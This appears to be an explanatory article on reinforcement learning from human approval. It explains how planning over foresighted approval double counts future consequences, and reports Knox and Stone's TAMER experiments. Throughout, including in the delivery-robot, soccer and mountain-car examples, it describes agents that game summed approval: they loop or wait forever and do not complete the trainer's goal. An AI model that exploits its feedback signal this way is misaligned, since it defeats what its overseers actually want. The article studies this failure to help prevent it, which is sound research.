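# Double counting foresight when an agent plans over human approval

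## Basic terms for approval, reward and planning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward often comes from another program, such as a video game that keeps score, but in some systems a person watches the agent and rewards it by judging what it does. People who judge an action tend to think about where it will lead, so their judgments often contain a forecast. The agent may also look ahead as it learns, and the same future consequences can then be counted twice.

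For example, suppose a chess teacher scores each of a pupil's moves from 0 to 10 for how good the resulting position looks. The teacher already takes future moves into account, so a quiet rook move that will win the opponent's queen three moves later earns a 9 before any piece is captured. A pupil who always plays the move the teacher would score highest will play about as well as the teacher can judge. But if the pupil tries to maximize the total score over the game, they have a reason to delay checkmate once they are winning, because every safe move adds another 9 and checkmate ends the scoring.

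An agent can use judgments that already account for future consequences, like the teacher's, one at a time, or it can add them up. Adding is standard in reinforcement learning and correct for ordinary rewards, but with judgments like these it can count the same future several times. "Double counting" is a descriptive label for this problem, which researchers have also discussed under other names. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), for example, describes "positive circuits", loops of behavior that give the agent a net gain in reward each time it repeats them.

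*Approval* means a number that a human or other overseer gives to an action, or a learned prediction of that number. Approval is *foresighted* when it already reflects the action's expected long-term consequences.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. In the chess example from McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), the state is the board position and an action is a legal move. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "take any undefended piece". A policy may also choose at random, with a set probability for each action.

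*Reward* is the number that the agent receives at each step. In the McGill example, it is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. A player who has just trapped the enemy queen has received no reward yet. Designers have good reason to reward only the result, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture many and still lose. The reward specifies what the designer wants, and the agent has to learn which moves achieve it.

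*Return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards marked down:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, rₜ is the reward at that step, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's. At γ = 0.9, a win one move from now is worth nine tenths of a win now. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, gives two reasons to discount: people prefer cash now to cash later, and an infinite sum of rewards may not converge to a finite value without discounting. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of rewards, while at γ = 0 it is only the current reward and the agent is *myopic*. In chess, with reward only for winning, a myopic agent would have no reason to prefer a move that forces mate on its next turn. A high discount factor means little discounting, so when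 Knox and Stone write of "low discounting", they mean an agent that looks far ahead.

The number of rewards to add up depends on the task. An *episodic* task stops at an end state, such as checkmate in chess, and then a new episode starts. Rewards from the new episode don't count toward the agent's behavior in the old one. A *continuing* task, such as keeping a building at a steady temperature, goes on indefinitely. Designers can sometimes choose between the two. For example, they can treat a program that plays game after game as starting over each time, or as playing one endless series in which rewards from later games also count toward moves in the current one.

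The return is a fact about the future, so an agent in the middle of a game has to work with forecasts of it. The *state value*, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy: how promising this position is for this player. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards: how promising the position is if the player castles now and then plays as usual. The two fit together in one equation:

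Q(s, a) = the expected value of r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leaves the agent. The *advantage* of an action is the gap between its value and the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Castling has a positive advantage if its expected result is better than that of the player's usual choice in the position. Under an optimal policy, the value of a state equals the value of the best action in it, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. A perfect move therefore has an advantage of 0 whether the game is won or lost.

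The term γ·V(s′) in the equation for Q accounts for all reward after the first step. OpenAI derives directly from the definition that the action with the highest Q under the optimal policy is optimal, so an agent that knows these action values can choose that action without searching further.

### Three readings of one judgment

A teacher who gives a score of "eight" could mean any of three things. The score may be a *reward*, which rates how good this moment is in itself. It may be *level approval*, which rates how good everything from here on will be, so it resembles an action value. Or it may be *difference approval*, which rates how much better or worse the action made things, so it resembles an advantage.

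The readings can give very different scores for the same move. Suppose a pupil gives up the queen and thereby forces mate four moves later. As a reward, the score should be unremarkable, since nobody has won yet. As level approval, it should be close to the maximum. As difference approval, it depends on the pupil. It should be high if the pupil would usually have missed the idea, and near zero if the pupil would have won just as surely without it. Now suppose a pupil in a hopeless position finds the most stubborn defense. A teacher giving level approval would mark the move low, because a loss is still likely, while an equally honest teacher giving difference approval might mark it high.

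Researchers have built learning methods on all three readings, and *APPLE* (2021), a paper on teaching a navigation system from human feedback, describes all three. TAMER, a framework in which people train an agent by rewarding it as it acts, treats the feedback as a value, the payoff to expect if the agent then behaves as the human wishes. Another framework, COACH, treats it as an advantage, and other methods treat it as reward.

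The first two readings differ on whether the score should depend on how the agent usually plays. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, call the TAMER reading policy-independent, because the same move in the same position should get the same score whoever plays it. The COACH reading is policy-dependent. A trainer may praise a beginner lavishly for a slightly better move and stop once the move has become a habit. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues for COACH by pointing out that the advantage has the same property, since an action's advantage gets closer to zero the more reliably the agent chooses it. A later analysis, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), assumes that the trainer's feedback f equals the advantage,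 f(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Actual feedback need not fit neatly into one category. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, rewards each action with the sum of an instantaneous reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the agent's future prospects. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) find it useful to think of these parts separately, but say that a practical system might produce both at once as a single number.

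Level approval is also only a forecast, and it can be wrong. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's "foresight value" as the benefit the person expects, given their beliefs about the world after interacting with an AI system. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before the purchase arrives is reporting a foresight value. The shopper's beliefs come partly from the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making the shopper too hopeful. An action value in the strict sense can't be inflated this way, because it depends on what will happen and not on anyone's opinion. How closely level approval resembles Q therefore depends on the overseer's judgment.

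A trainer who presses a key for +1 sends the same signal whether they were thinking "good position", "you are going to win" or "better than last time", so the number alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Zhang and colleagues warn that the nature of the feedback may vary with the task and the trainer. Some trainers mostly reward correct actions and let mistakes pass, while others mostly punish. Silence can mean approval or disapproval, depending on the trainer's instructions. Feedback can also change within a single training run, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists it among the things that change while a modern system learns.

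So the designer has to guess, and builds the guess into the algorithm. Knox and Stone separate the *learning objective*, the quantity that the agent maximizes, from the *task objective*, what the trainer wants done. An agent can do very well on the first and badly on the second. The choice of discount factor is one such guess. Setting it to 0 treats each number as already accounting for all the future consequences that matter, while setting it close to 1 treats each number as accounting for none of them, so that the agent must add them itself. Knox and Stone argue that designers should choose a discount factor to suit the feedback people actually give, rather than count on people to adjust their feedback to the algorithm.

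### Two senses of planning

It is tempting to say that an agent with a discount factor of 0 does not plan. The chess pupil shows why that is too quick. A pupil who cares only about the teacher's score for the next move still has to work out what the teacher will think of it, and the teacher thinks several moves deep. The pupil may have to follow the same lines of play just as far. All of this looking ahead serves to predict one number correctly. The rule for choosing is short:

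choose the action a with the highest approval(s, a)

This is the *myopic use of approval*, and it is compatible with considerable foresight. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to language models, which learn only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and yet write coherent paragraphs. They argue that training on single steps can produce farsighted behavior if the reward for each step already reflects the anticipated future. A myopic agent also has less need to know whether approval is a level or a difference. V(s) is the same for every action available in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change the order of the actions. Level approval and difference approval therefore lead to the same choice, as long as both refer to the same policy.

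The other kind of planning aims at approval still to come:

choose the action a with the highest expected approval(s, a) + γ·approval(s′, a′) + γ²·approval(s″, a″) + …

where the primes mark the states and actions that follow. This is *planning over approval*. It is ordinary reinforcement learning with approval in the place of reward, and the agent now has a reason to steer toward situations in which it expects high scores, whatever it does there to earn them.

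This second kind of planning is useful when the numbers really are rewards, because it lets a trainer teach a task with a very simple signal. Knox and Stone give the example of a signal that is −1 for every step except the one that reaches the goal, which gets 0. From that alone, a planning agent can find a route, perhaps a better one than the trainer knew, and can find another if something blocks the first. A myopic agent would learn nothing useful from this signal, so the trainer would have to guide it at every choice.

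Only an agent that plans over approval can double count, because it adds approvals together. An agent that predicts a single approval never does this, however deeply it thinks, though it can still misjudge or mislead the overseer. If the planning agent adds up level approval, each score already includes much of what the later scores include. For example, a checkmate ten moves away raises the teacher's score for each of the ten moves that lead to it, so a pupil who maximizes the total counts the same checkmate ten times. Whether this changes the pupil's choice of move depends on the totals for the alternatives, which have to be calculated.

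## What happens when an agent adds up approval that already looks ahead

The smallest task that shows the effect has one state and two actions. A delivery robot stands at a customer's door with a parcel. If it chooses "finish", it hands over the parcel, earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. If it chooses "wait", it earns 0 and stays at the door. The task's discount factor, γ, is 0.9.

The best policy is to finish at once, so the state value and the action value of "finish" are both 10. The action value of "wait" is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, assuming the robot delivers the parcel on the next step. An overseer who gives accurate level approval therefore scores "finish" 10 and "wait" 9. A robot that uses this approval myopically compares the two scores and hands over the parcel.

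Now let the robot plan over the same approval. It needs a discount factor for adding up the scores, which can differ from the task's. Call it the *planning discount*, β. A robot that waits n times and then finishes collects n scores of 9 and one of 10:

9 + 9β + 9β² + … + 9βⁿ⁻¹ + 10βⁿ

At β = 0.9 this equals 90 − 80 × 0.9ⁿ, which grows with every extra wait, while the task's actual return, 10 × 0.9ⁿ, shrinks.

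| Waits before finishing | Summed approval | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 3.5 |
| never finishes | 90 | 0 |

So the planning robot stands at the door forever, although the overseer scored "finish" higher than "wait" at every step.

The robot stalls even when it plans very little. Finishing now is worth 10, and waiting once before finishing is worth 9 + 10β, which is more whenever the planning discount β is above 0.1. After the wait the robot is in the same state with the same two options, so it waits again. Knox and Stone note that designers who program the reward themselves rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. An overseer who takes a longer view makes the problem worse. If γ is 0.99, "wait" scores 9.9 and the robot stalls whenever β is above 0.01. The threshold for β in this task is 1 − γ.

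Part of the problem is that each 9 depends on a false forecast, since the overseer expects the robot to finish on the next step and it waits instead. But accurate forecasts would not be enough to fix this. Suppose the overseer knows the robot's plan and scores each action by its actual return, so that an action k steps before the delivery scores 10 × 0.9ᵏ and the delivery itself scores 10. A robot that never delivers now gets 0 at every step. But with β = 0.9, a plan with n waits totals (n + 1) × 10 × 0.9ⁿ, because the single reward is included in n + 1 separate scores. That total is 10 for finishing at once and peaks at about 38.7 for eight or nine waits, so the robot delivers the parcel late. This double counting involves no forecasting error. When the two discount factors are equal, adding up accurate level approval counts a reward k steps away k + 1 times.

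### The same choice with difference approval

An overseer who reports differences subtracts the state value, 10, from both scores. "Finish" gets 0 and "wait" gets −1. A robot that waits n times before finishing now collects

−(1 + β + β² + … + βⁿ⁻¹)

which is negative for any number of waits, while finishing at once collects 0. At β = 0.9, one wait costs 1 and waiting forever costs 10. "Finish" wins at every planning discount from 0 to 1.

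The same holds beyond this example. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that an agent can treat exact optimal advantages as rewards, and plan over them with any discount factor, without changing which policies are optimal.

The proof is short. The advantage under an optimal policy, A*(s, a), is 0 for the best action in each state and never positive. Numbers that are never positive cannot add up to a positive total, so no plan from any state can collect more than 0. An agent that takes a best action at every step collects exactly 0. The highest total available from every state is therefore 0, and the value of taking action a now and planning perfectly afterwards is

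A*(s, a) + β × 0 = A*(s, a)

The planning discount has dropped out. The agent ranks its actions by their advantages alone, exactly as a myopic agent would.

So planning over exact advantages is harmless but useless. Knox and colleagues call it a waste of computation and of trial runs, since the agent could simply pick the action with the highest advantage. The guarantee covers only scores whose maximum in every state is 0, and an agent that learns its advantages from people will make some errors, so its scores may not meet that condition.

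Tasks in which delay carries no penalty are an exception. If γ were 1, waiting at the door and then finishing would be worth 10, the same as finishing now. Both actions would have an advantage of 0, so a robot could wait forever without losing any points. Using the scores myopically would not help, because the two actions would still tie. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) excludes such cases by assuming that every policy eventually reaches the end of an undiscounted task.

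### A generous rater

The proof holds only if the best action scores exactly 0, and a person may well find it odd to give a perfect move no credit. Suppose the overseer judges the differences between actions correctly but adds a constant c to every score, so "finish" gets c and "wait" gets c − 1. Knox and Stone found that people who train agents tend to be generous in this way.

The constant means nothing to a myopic robot, because c is always more than c − 1. A planning robot compares c for finishing now with (c − 1) + βc for waiting once and then finishing. Waiting wins when

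βc > 1

At β = 0.9, waiting forever outscores finishing once c exceeds about 1.11. With c = 2, "finish" scores 2 and "wait" scores 1. Finishing at once collects 2 in total, but waiting forever collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot loses a point by waiting, as it should, but gains more than a point from the scores that follow. The constant would cancel if both plans had the same number of steps, but the robot receives no more scores after it finishes.

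Level approval in this task is the case c = 10, because adding 10 to the differences 0 and −1 gives the scores 10 and 9. The condition βc > 1 then becomes β > 0.1, the threshold found earlier.

A harsh rater causes the opposite error. Suppose the agent should continue a task indefinitely, with an advantage of 0 for "continue" and −5 for "quit". If the rater subtracts 1 from every score, then at β = 0.9 continuing forever totals −10 and quitting totals −6, so the agent quits.

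Such a constant can appear even when the people judging the agent are neither generous nor harsh. Some systems learn their scores from comparisons, in which a person watches two stretches of behavior of equal length and says which is better. Adding the same constant to every step's score changes both totals equally, so, as Knox and colleagues point out, the scores fit the comparisons equally well whatever the constant is. The learning program therefore learns a value of c that no person chose, and if tasks can end, that value can determine whether the agent prefers to end them.

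One remedy is to make the task endless. Suppose that after delivering a parcel, the robot is at the next door with another one, and treats this as the same state as before. Finishing a delivery still scores c and waiting still scores c − 1, but every plan now continues forever and includes the constant c at every step. Always finishing is worth c/(1 − β) and always waiting is worth (c − 1)/(1 − β). With c = 2 and β = 0.9, these are 20 and 10, so the robot delivers. Finishing is worth more for any c, positive or negative, and any β below 1.

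If the overseer also took the later parcels into account, the state value would rise to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 and the action value of waiting to 90. The difference would be 10 points instead of 1, but the agent would make the same choice. Knox and Stone state the general rule that adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy of a task that ends, but not that of a continuing task.

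### Level approval in a task that never ends

With endless parcels, the robot would deliver under level approval too. That result is special to a task with one state, where level approval and difference approval are always the same distance apart. In general

level approval = difference approval + V(s)

and V(s) changes from state to state. An agent that adds up level approval collects V(s) at every step, so it has a reason to stay where V(s) is high, whether or not the task ever ends.

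A robot is practicing soccer shots. From the square beside the goal, it can score, which gives a reward of 10 and sends it to a square three moves further back. Each move toward the goal gives a reward of 0. A full round takes four steps, one shot and three moves. Beside the goal, the robot can also wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it where it is. The practice goes on forever, and γ is again 0.9.

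The best policy is to score at every opportunity. The next shot always comes four steps after the last, so the value V of standing beside the goal satisfies

V = 10 + 0.9⁴ × V

which gives V = 10/(1 − 0.6561), or about 29.1. The squares one, two and three moves away are worth 26.2, 23.6 and 21.2. From these values an accurate overseer would give the following scores.

| Action | Level approval | Difference approval |
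|---|---|---|
| Score, beside the goal | 29.1 | 0 |
| Move, from three squares back | 21.2 | 0 |
| Move, from two squares back | 23.6 | 0 |
| Move, from one square back | 26.2 | 0 |
| Wait, beside the goal | 26.2 | −2.9 |

A myopic robot compares 29.1 with 26.2 beside the goal and shoots. It collects the 10 points every four steps, as the overseer wants.

A robot that plans over level approval with β = 0.9 adds up the scores for a whole round. Starting with the shot, the four discounted scores are 29.1, 19.1, 19.1 and 19.1, which total about 86.3. The round repeats every four steps, so scoring forever is worth 86.3/(1 − 0.6561), or about 251. Waiting beside the goal forever is worth 26.17/(1 − 0.9), or about 262, so the robot stops shooting. A single goal followed by waiting is worth only about 258, because the three low-scoring moves on the way back lose more approval than the shot gains.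 The robot's return in actual reward falls from 29.1 to 0.

A robot that discounted future steps less would also choose to wait, because waiting scores 26.2 per step and the four scores in the shooting round average 25.0. The robot prefers waiting at any planning discount above about 0.47. That is higher than the 0.1 threshold in the parcel task, so the robot has to look further ahead before it goes wrong, but the threshold is still far below the usual settings.

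A stricter rater can't fix this either. Subtracting 25 points from every rating lowers both totals by 250, so waiting still leads by about 11. Subtracting the value of the current state works because it removes exactly the part of the rating that made standing near the goal attractive. With difference approval, scoring forever totals 0 and waiting forever totals about −29.1. Adding a constant to these differences is harmless because the task never ends.

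### Potential-based shaping

Designers of ordinary reward functions faced a similar problem in the 1990s. When the real reward is rare, an agent may take a long time to find it, so designers add bonuses for apparent progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. These bonuses can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

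The best-known case is a simulated bicycle. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded their agent for driving toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Klassen's slides give a simplified version in which each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so each trip forward and back earns a total of 1. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than any finite reward at the goal.

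The fix is to subtract as much reward for a step back as the bonus adds for a step forward. In the slides, successive positions have the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the reward for each step is the change in value minus 1. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 in total, the same as before the designer added a bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

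F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. Whatever potential the designer picks, the optimal policies stay the same. The reason is that the bonuses cancel when the agent adds them up with the same discount factor γ. Over three steps, for example:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only the two ends. This is called a *telescoping* sum. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which applies shaping to rewards for robotic manipulation, carries out the same cancellation for any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, γ shrinks the last term toward 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state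 and not on its actions, so it cannot affect the agent's choices.

If the task ends, the designer must choose the end state's potential carefully. The usual choice is 0, which *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses in a proof for tasks of fixed length. Other choices can go wrong. Suppose that in the parcel task the doorstep has a potential of 10 and the end state has a potential of −20. Finishing then earns 10 + 0.9 × (−20) − 10 = −18, while waiting forever totals −10, so the robot again refuses to finish.

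Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later described every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies. Bonuses that aren't guaranteed to preserve them can still work. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct bonuses of this kind.

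The link to approval comes from choosing the state value itself as the potential. The shaped reward is then

r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

and its expected value is the advantage, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derive in one line from the definition of Q. The numbers from both examples agree. Finishing gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 and waiting at the door gives 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. A shot at goal gives 10 + 19.1 − 29.1 = 0. Difference approval is thus ordinary reward with a shaping bonus already in it. Level approval is r + γ·V(s′), the same expression without the last term. It credits the agent with the value of the state it is moving to and never charges it for the value of the state it is leaving, so nothing cancels and the values pile up.

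Shaping also protects against some mistakes by the overseer. The shaping theorem holds for any potential, including a badly mistaken estimate of V, as long as the planning discount equals the task's. The earlier proof allows any planning discount but requires exact optimal advantages. Suppose the overseer believes that standing at the door is worth 20 instead of 10, and scores each action by its true reward plus the change in this estimated value. "Finish" gets 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 and "wait" gets 0 + 18 − 20 = −2, so a myopic robot keeps waiting. A robot that plans with β = 0.9 finds that waiting forever totals −20 and that waiting once before finishing totals −11, so it finishes at once. If its planning discount is below 0.8, too little of the overseer's error cancels and the robot waits.

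## TAMER agents in tasks that end at a goal

The delivery robot's overseer scored every action exactly. Human trainers react late, lose interest and praise as they please, so experiments are needed to show what happens when an agent plans over their approval. Several of these experiments use TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework that Knox and Stone (2008) introduced so that people who cannot program could teach an agent just by judging what it does.

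### From key press to action

In mountain car, one of the test tasks, a simulated car starts in a valley between two steep hills and has to drive back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top of one of them. The trainer watches on a screen and presses one key to reward the car and another to punish it. The program records these presses as +1 and −1.

In mountain car, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately, so the program has to estimate which action a press refers to. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that a trainer needs at least 0.2 seconds to react, and for this task they treat every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Each recent action gets a share of the press equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. If the press comes just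 as an action ends, that action gets nothing, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each. In Tetris, an action is the placement of a whole piece, so the trainer has time to judge each one.

The program then fits a model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the human reward for taking action a in state s. After each press it compares the prediction with the actual reward and corrects the model slightly:

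new weights = old weights + step size × (reward − prediction) × features

The features are numbers that describe the state and the action, and the weights set how much each feature adds to the prediction. When the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied. This is supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to labeled examples, and it doesn't involve forecasting later rewards.

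The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval in its current state. Only the order of the predictions matters, so if the model ranks the actions as the trainer would, the agent behaves as it would with the trainer's own ratings. The agent doesn't need to try actions at random, because a trainer who dislikes an action can punish it until another has a higher prediction, and the agent then tries that one.

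Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game their agents cleared an average of 66 lines. A reinforcement learning program that learned from the game's own score reached 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other programs trained over thousands of games did far better, and the best cleared more than 580,000 lines. Knox and Stone expected TAMER to have such a limit, because a TAMER agent can learn only what its trainer can teach.

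### The case for a discount factor of 0

TAMER uses approval myopically, with a discount factor of 0, because Knox and Stone (2008) assumed that the trainer already takes each action's long-term implications into account.

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, illustrate this with checkers. A program that learns only from wins and losses must work out which moves led to the result. A human trainer can see where a bad move will lead and punish it at once, even if it loses no pieces, so the agent doesn't have to forecast the consequences itself. Knox and his colleagues presented this as an untested conjecture, although they thought the Tetris results supported it.

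At this stage they saw little danger in planning over such feedback. They wrote that reinforcement learning might work with it but would add unnecessary computation, since the trainer's judgments already define a policy. This is true of exact advantages, but it proved too optimistic for the numbers that trainers actually gave.

Designers of other systems had already used short horizons, apparently without remarking on it. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from earlier work on learning from human reward and found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, at or below the bottom of the usual range. At 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for about 6% of its full value. A project that trained a prosthesis controller used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13%. Knox and Stone had to write to other researchers for some of these values. They were the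 first to point out the pattern, and they then looked for a reason for it.

### Positive circuits

In many tasks an agent can return to a state it has already visited, for instance by walking in a circle. Such a loop is called a positive circuit if the trainer's rewards and punishments over one lap add up to more than zero.

In an episodic task with a discount factor of 1, repeating a circuit with positive total reward forever gives a higher return than any route to the goal. The circuit's return is infinite, while the return from reaching the goal is finite, no matter how much the trainer praises the agent for getting there.

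A discount factor below 1 makes the loop's return finite, but that return may still be larger than the return from reaching the goal. If the loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, circling forever is worth about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, 5 at 0.9 and 1.7 at 0.7. At 0, only the reward for the next step counts, so the trainer can get the agent to leave the loop by rewarding the correct step out more than the next step around.

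Whether people create positive circuits depends on how they reward, and they tend to reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone studied 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in mountain car. Over the whole session, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Success doesn't explain this, because even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment. In an earlier experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers rewarded more often than they punished during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst.

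A trainer could in principle avoid the problem by making sure that no loop of actions earns a positive total reward. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would find this very unnatural, and they predicted that agents with low discount factors would do better in tasks that end at a goal.

### Old trainers, new discount factors

For their first test, Knox and Stone reused the mountain-car sessions. They fitted a model to each of the 19 trainers' recorded key presses and froze it, so that the same model could supply the reward for many agents. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent on each model at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode ended when the car reached the goal or after 400 steps. Each agent learned for 4,000 episodes, and Knox and Stone measured its final performance over the last 500.

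At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, a car that used up its 400 steps every time. At 0.99, 18 of them did. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and each drove around roughly the same loop until time ran out. Many cars reached the goal early in training but stopped doing so as the program got better at collecting reward.

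The agents had done what they were programmed to do. With all 19 models, agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. For 16 of the 19, every discount factor that led to complete failure also yielded more reward than every discount factor that did not. Earning more of the trainers' predicted approval no longer meant doing what the trainers wanted, although the original agents had learned to drive up the hill from the same judgments.

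At discount factors between 0 and 1, the results depend partly on the learning program, because a different program might have found behavior that earned even more reward. At a discount factor of 1 this doesn't matter, because no behavior can do better than a loop that has a positive total reward and can go on forever.

A more serious caveat is that the trainers had all taught TAMER agents, which respond only to the next reward, and people probably adapt to the learner they are teaching. Someone teaching a myopic car can praise every good push, because the car won't stay in the valley to collect more praise. If the car had started to circle, the same person might have punished it. The frozen models could not change their feedback in this way, so the test may have made planning look worse than it would be with a trainer present.

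### Live trainers in a grid world

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained the planning agents directly. The task was a maze of 30 squares, and the shortest path from start to goal took 19 moves. Trainers were told to teach the agent, a small green robot, to find the water as fast as possible. The agent moved about every 0.8 seconds. Between moves it recalculated the value of every square about 40 times, using the latest model of the trainer's rewards, so it nearly always followed the best plan for those rewards. If it performed poorly, the likely cause would be the objective rather than slow learning.

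The trainers were online workers. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each one to an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they removed incomplete sessions and people who gave almost no feedback, the groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 members. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

Agents succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to compare how many agents in each group reached the water all five times.

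| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | 0.4444 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 0.0325 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.0006 |

The gap between discount factors of 0 and 1 is hard to attribute to chance, since one that large would appear about 6 times in 10,000 if the discount factor made no difference. The groups are so small that only one set of counts fits the p-values, with success for all ten agents at a discount factor of 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The study was too small to show whether 0.7 is any worse than 0.

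The trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor. At 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote afterwards that the reward key got little response and that only the punishment key worked. But adapting was often not enough. When Knox and Stone treated each trainer's final model as a reward function and searched it for loops, they found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 models. With a discount factor of 1, an agent planning over any of those 35 would have kept circling instead of going to the water.

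Within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any agent that did. The ratio at which agents began to fail also fell as the discount factor rose, as one would expect if longer planning makes generosity more harmful. These correlations don't establish that generosity caused the failures, partly because trainers may have changed how they rewarded when their agents were failing. In the same paper, Knox and Stone call positive circuits their "speculative explanation" for the effect of discounting.

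### Foresight or generosity

Knox and Stone explain the failure by the trainers' generosity alone. Their explanation would hold even if the trainers didn't consider the future, since a constant bonus was enough to keep the delivery robot at the door. So the experiments show that planning over human approval can fail badly, but not that it fails because the agent counts the same future twice.

The two causes look similar in a small example. A robot is four steps from a goal worth 10, and the task's discount factor is 0.9. One trainer gives level approval, and another gives difference approval plus a bonus of 8.6, so both give the same average score for a correct step.

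| Action | Level approval | Difference approval plus 8.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First correct step | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Second correct step | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Third correct step | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Last step, into the goal | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Wait beside the goal | 9.0 | 7.6 |

If the robot plans over either column with a discount factor of 0.9, it waits beside the goal forever. Both trainers have created a positive circuit, and an observer could not tell from the robot's waiting alone which of them had trained it.

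Subtracting 8.6, the average score for a correct step, from every score separates the two cases. With the generous trainer, correct steps now earn 0 and waiting earns −1, so the robot finishes. With level approval, finishing earns 1.4, but each wait earns 0.4, which adds up to about 4 over an endless wait, so the robot stays where it is. The experimenter has to base the constant on the average correct step, because subtracting a much larger number would make every score negative and drive the robot to the goal in both cases. Knox and Stone considered making all human reward negative as a practical remedy but rejected it, because it works only if every possible ending is one the trainer wants.

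Another test is whether praise grows as the goal gets closer. Level approval grows because a nearby success is discounted less, while a constant bonus stays the same. Over the 19 moves of the grid world, with a discount factor of 0.9, level approval for the last correct step would be almost seven times that for the first. An experimenter could also keep a step the same but make the goal more valuable or the remaining path longer. The score for that step should then change if the trainer reports the whole value of the future, but not if the trainer only marks the step as correct.

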